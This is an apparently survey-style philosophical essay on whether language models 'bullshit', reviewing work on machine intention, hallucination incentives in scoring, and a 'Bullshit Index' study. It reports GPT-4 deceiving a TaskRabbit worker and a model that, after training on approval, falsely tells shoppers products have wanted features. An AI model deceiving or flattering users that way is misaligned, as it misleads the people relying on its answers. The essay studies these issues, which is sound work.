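"ChatGPT is bullshit" (Hicks et al.) relies on a teleological notion of intention, because it infers what ChatGPT intends from what its behaviour is for. A causalist would reject this inference unless someone found the right sort of inner state in ChatGPT. Many teleologists would reject it too. A stick insect's shape serves to make birds mistake the insect for a twig, but the insect doesn't intend to fool them. On Millikan's account, an intention must also represent the result it is there to produce, so the paper would need evidence that ChatGPT represents its users as being misled.

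The intentional stance doesn't clearly support them either. Frankish took the same stance and found that he could easily predict ChatGPT's answers about Balzac's wedding by assuming it was trying to give truthful and informative replies. Perhaps the better interpretation depends on the question. When someone asks about an obscure person, we may predict the model's answer better by assuming it wants to sound right.

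Even if ChatGPT intends to imitate human speech, it may not intend to mislead anyone. A comedian who imitates a politician isn't trying to make the audience think she is him. Imitation is an attempt to mislead only if its purpose requires someone to be fooled. Under Ward and colleagues' test for intention, the question is whether the imitation would still be worthwhile if users already knew ChatGPT was a program without beliefs. It seems that it would, since people who rate a chatbot's replies know they are rating a chatbot and still prefer fluent ones. GPT-4's message to the TaskRabbit worker was different, because the worker might have refused to help if he had known he was dealing with a machine.

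The argument is also in tension with itself, because ChatGPT cannot intend to mislead anyone if it has no intentions, and if it does have them, people who take it for a speaker with intentions are right about that much. Hicks and his co-authors could say instead that ChatGPT has an agenda but hides what it is, for example by appearing to inform a user when it is trying to please her. This would be much closer to Frankfurt's Fourth of July speaker, but having the function of imitating speech would not show that ChatGPT has such an agenda.

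"ChatGPT is bullshit" has a less controversial claim to fall back on, that the bullshitter may be the person using ChatGPT. A student who has it write her essay, and doesn't care whether the essay is true, misleads her teacher about what she has been doing. This claim requires no theory of machine intention, but we learn little about ChatGPT from it, because she could do the same with an essay she bought.

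### Can a machine without intentions say anything?

Sarah Fisher (2024) questions whether the argument for soft bullshit works for a machine without a mind. One worry is that lacking concern for something is not the same as being indifferent to it. A man who has never heard of cricket isn't indifferent to the score in the way that someone who hears it and shrugs is. Fisher is willing to set this aside, but she thinks there is a more basic problem. Wind in the trees may make a sound like "shh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't say anything, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

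Fisher still thinks that language models do something very like bullshitting, so she defines a version that requires no mind. *Mindless bullshitting* is responding to a request for facts with content that could be true or false, without having assessed whether it is true. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. The response described a garden party in 1992 and Major's good-natured smile as he emerged from the water. A month later, the same prompt produced a response that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher didn't know what had changed, but she took the second response to illustrate how checks could stop a model from bullshitting. On her definition, a model that looks up an answer is not bullshitting even if its source is wrong.

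Hicks and his co-authors reply that a model connected to a database uses what it finds only to make its answers more convincing, as a student might cite books she hasn't read. If that is how a model uses a search engine, looking something up does not assess whether it is true. Fisher's definition therefore seems to require that the purpose of a check be to get the answer right. An experimenter could test for this by giving the model a reliable source that would make its answer less convincing to the user. If the user is sure that a bridge opened in 1934 and the source gives 1932, a model that uses sources only to persuade her should ignore the source.

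Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further than Fisher, since they deny that a model's sentences have any literal meaning. If a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment depends on what she intends. She need not think about which one she means. It is enough for the thought of the animal to explain why she used the word, which they call an implicit intention. They deny that language models have even implicit intentions, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers in both cases.

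Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model can instead borrow the meanings of words from the people who wrote its training text. Someone whose only information about the mathematician Peano is one false sentence can still refer to him by name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, your use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor.

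If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, language models can neither lie nor bullshit in any sense that requires saying something. But their example of "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the list of numbers for the word is the same only when it enters the network. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so the model's activations can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The experiment in which a model wrote towards the word "rabbit" also found an internal representation that helped explain what the model wrote, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. They could reply that this representation was only of the word "rabbit", not the animal.

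### Judging answers and not speakers

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) prefer to ask whether a model's output is bullshit, rather than whether the model is a bullshitter. Wyatt's *Output first* reports three reasons they give. Models that developers have trained to be correct are not wholly indifferent to truth, but they still produce some bullshit. Judging outputs also avoids treating a model as a person who could care about the truth but doesn't. Finally, it allows that only some outputs are bullshit, whereas Hicks and his co-authors have to say that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit, even when it is right.

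Wyatt illustrates the last reason with two cases. In the first, ChatGPT gives him a list of five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the second, Claude reviews a draft of his article and finds real flaws in it, and it would be strange to call that review bullshit. He proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims.

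This definition also covers an example from Florian Cova. A tourist in a pompous French restaurant points to an item on the menu, and the waiter tells him it is the "Prince of the Seas" in a sauce of the fruits of Provence. It turns out to be sardines in oil. The name has some connection with the dish, but it doesn't help the tourist decide what to order.

However, Wyatt's definition seems to include honest mistakes. A librarian who checks an out-of-date page and gives a visitor the wrong opening hours doesn't help him, but few people would call her answer bullshit. Easwaran objects more generally that we already have the word "nonsense" for worthless statements, and that it is useful for "bullshit", like "lie", to depend on the speaker's state of mind. The difference matters in practice because updating the page will correct the librarian's answer, but it won't help if she makes up the hours.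 The definition helps a user decide which answers to throw away, but is less useful for predicting what the system will do next.

In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) thinks these replies do not fully answer Hicks and his co-authors on their own terms. He argues that their critique has implausible implications and that we can learn something about the function of language models from its failure. He distinguishes several accounts of function, drawing partly on Larry Wright, who held that a thing's function is roughly an effect that explains why it is there.

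On Wright's account, ChatGPT's main function may not be to imitate human speech. If a company keeps a chatbot because its answers to customers are usually correct, giving correct answers is one of its functions. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that the company's reasons don't change how the model works. But their own argument relies on the designers' purposes, so they would have to explain why those count and the company's do not. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025), written for a general audience, calls for concepts that pick out particular kinds of faulty output or use, instead of a moral judgement on the whole technology.

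### Does training reward truth?

The premise that designers build language models to be convincing rather than accurate is partly a claim about training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) defends a similar claim. Developers who train a model on people's ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, and the paper argues that none of these encodes truth. It calls the result *structural indifference*, meaning that "truth carries no gradient". In other words, making a reply more accurate doesn't in itself change how training adjusts the model's weights.

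This is true only if raters don't check the facts. If they look up dates and give lower scores to answers that get them wrong, accuracy does affect the weights.

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that has to pass a set of tests. A wrong sum gets no reward, however convincing the explanation. This training favours being correct over sounding correct, except where a wrong answer can pass the checks. The same model may still be inaccurate about John Major, since perhaps nobody has checked its answers to questions like that.

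Nor does rewarding correct answers stop a model from making things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem back to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They compare writing true sentences with the easier task of sorting sentences into valid ones and errors. If a model cannot tell a person's real birthday from the 364 wrong dates, it will probably write some wrong ones. They prove that, apart from some correction terms that are often small,

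rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. This applies to models whose probabilities match those in the training text. The paper denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can avoid such errors by saying "I don't know".

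The usual tests discourage a model from saying so. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, so it always pays to guess. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

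*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. One that is 60% sure can expect −0.6 and should say that it doesn't know.

In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told four leading models the scoring rules for a set of factual questions. The models declined to answer more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher. This is some evidence against complete indifference to truth, because a higher penalty gives a model a reason to decline only if its answer might be wrong. But the models were badly overconfident. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better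 by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in exams. A student who guesses cares whether her answer is true, because she gets the mark only if it is right, but she doesn't care whether she knows it. If a model guesses for the same sort of reason, Hicks and his co-authors are wrong to call it indifferent to truth, but they could still complain that it presents guesses as knowledge. An examiner expects some guessing, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a bridge may not. Still, the scoring rewards the model for being right and not for hiding its uncertainty, so it gives us little reason to think the model *intends* to mislead the user about how much it knows.

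### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure a model's indifference to truth. Their *Bullshit Index* compares what a model believes with what it claims. To estimate its belief in a statement, they ask it a multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives to the answer that the statement is true. They then record whether it claims the statement is true when it talks to a user. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims:

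*r* = (mean belief when it claims "true" − mean belief when it claims "false") / *σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the model's beliefs, and *q* is the proportion of statements that it claims are true. An index near 0 means that the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they hardly depend on them at all. For example, three models might have the same beliefs about four statements but make different claims:

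| Belief that the statement is true | Sincere model | Lying model | Indifferent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | True | False | True |
| 0.8 | True | False | False |
| 0.2 | False | True | False |
| 0.1 | False | True | True |
| **Index** | **0.01** | **0.01** | **1** |

The lying model scores as low as the sincere one because its claims depend just as closely on what it believes. This fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake also scores low.

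In the main experiment, two small language models played a shop assistant helping a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature, and compared each model before and after training on human approval. When the assistant had no information about the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When the assistant knew that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The index rose by 0.285. The model's claims depended less on its beliefs after training, though the beliefs themselves had not become much less accurate.

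The training also made the model's evaluators happier, and they now gave over 80% of its replies the top rating. In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Llama-2-7b's reply before the training was that the type of screen wasn't specified for two of the televisions. Its reply afterwards was that those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.987 for GPT-4o on a different set of scenarios, but this figure is hard to interpret. They used only scenarios in which the product had a known fault that the assistant ought to disclose. A perfectly honest model would disclose it every time, so its claims would never vary and the index would be undefined. A nearly honest model could have an index close to 1 if its few lapses were unrelated to small differences in its beliefs. The result for the shop assistant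 is more informative because the truth varied there.

The index measures, at most, the indifference to truth that hard and soft bullshit have in common. It doesn't measure intention, since someone writing a novel, someone answering at random and Frankfurt's Fourth of July speaker could all score 1. Liang and colleagues say we should consider a model's "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritises, but their formula has no term for outcomes.

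The comparison before and after training provides better evidence about purpose. It suggests that the model makes its false claims because such claims won approval, which would make winning approval their purpose in the etiological sense. But, as with the model that agreed with users' dates, this may be only a fixed habit, since the claim that won approval in these scenarios was always that the product had what the customer wanted. An experimenter could add a customer who wants a television *without* internet features for privacy reasons. If the model tells other customers that a television has those features but tells her that it doesn't, it is adapting its claims to what each customer wants to hear. For this to be hard bullshit, the model would also have to be trying to hide what it was doing, for instance by telling her that it had checked the specifications when it had not.
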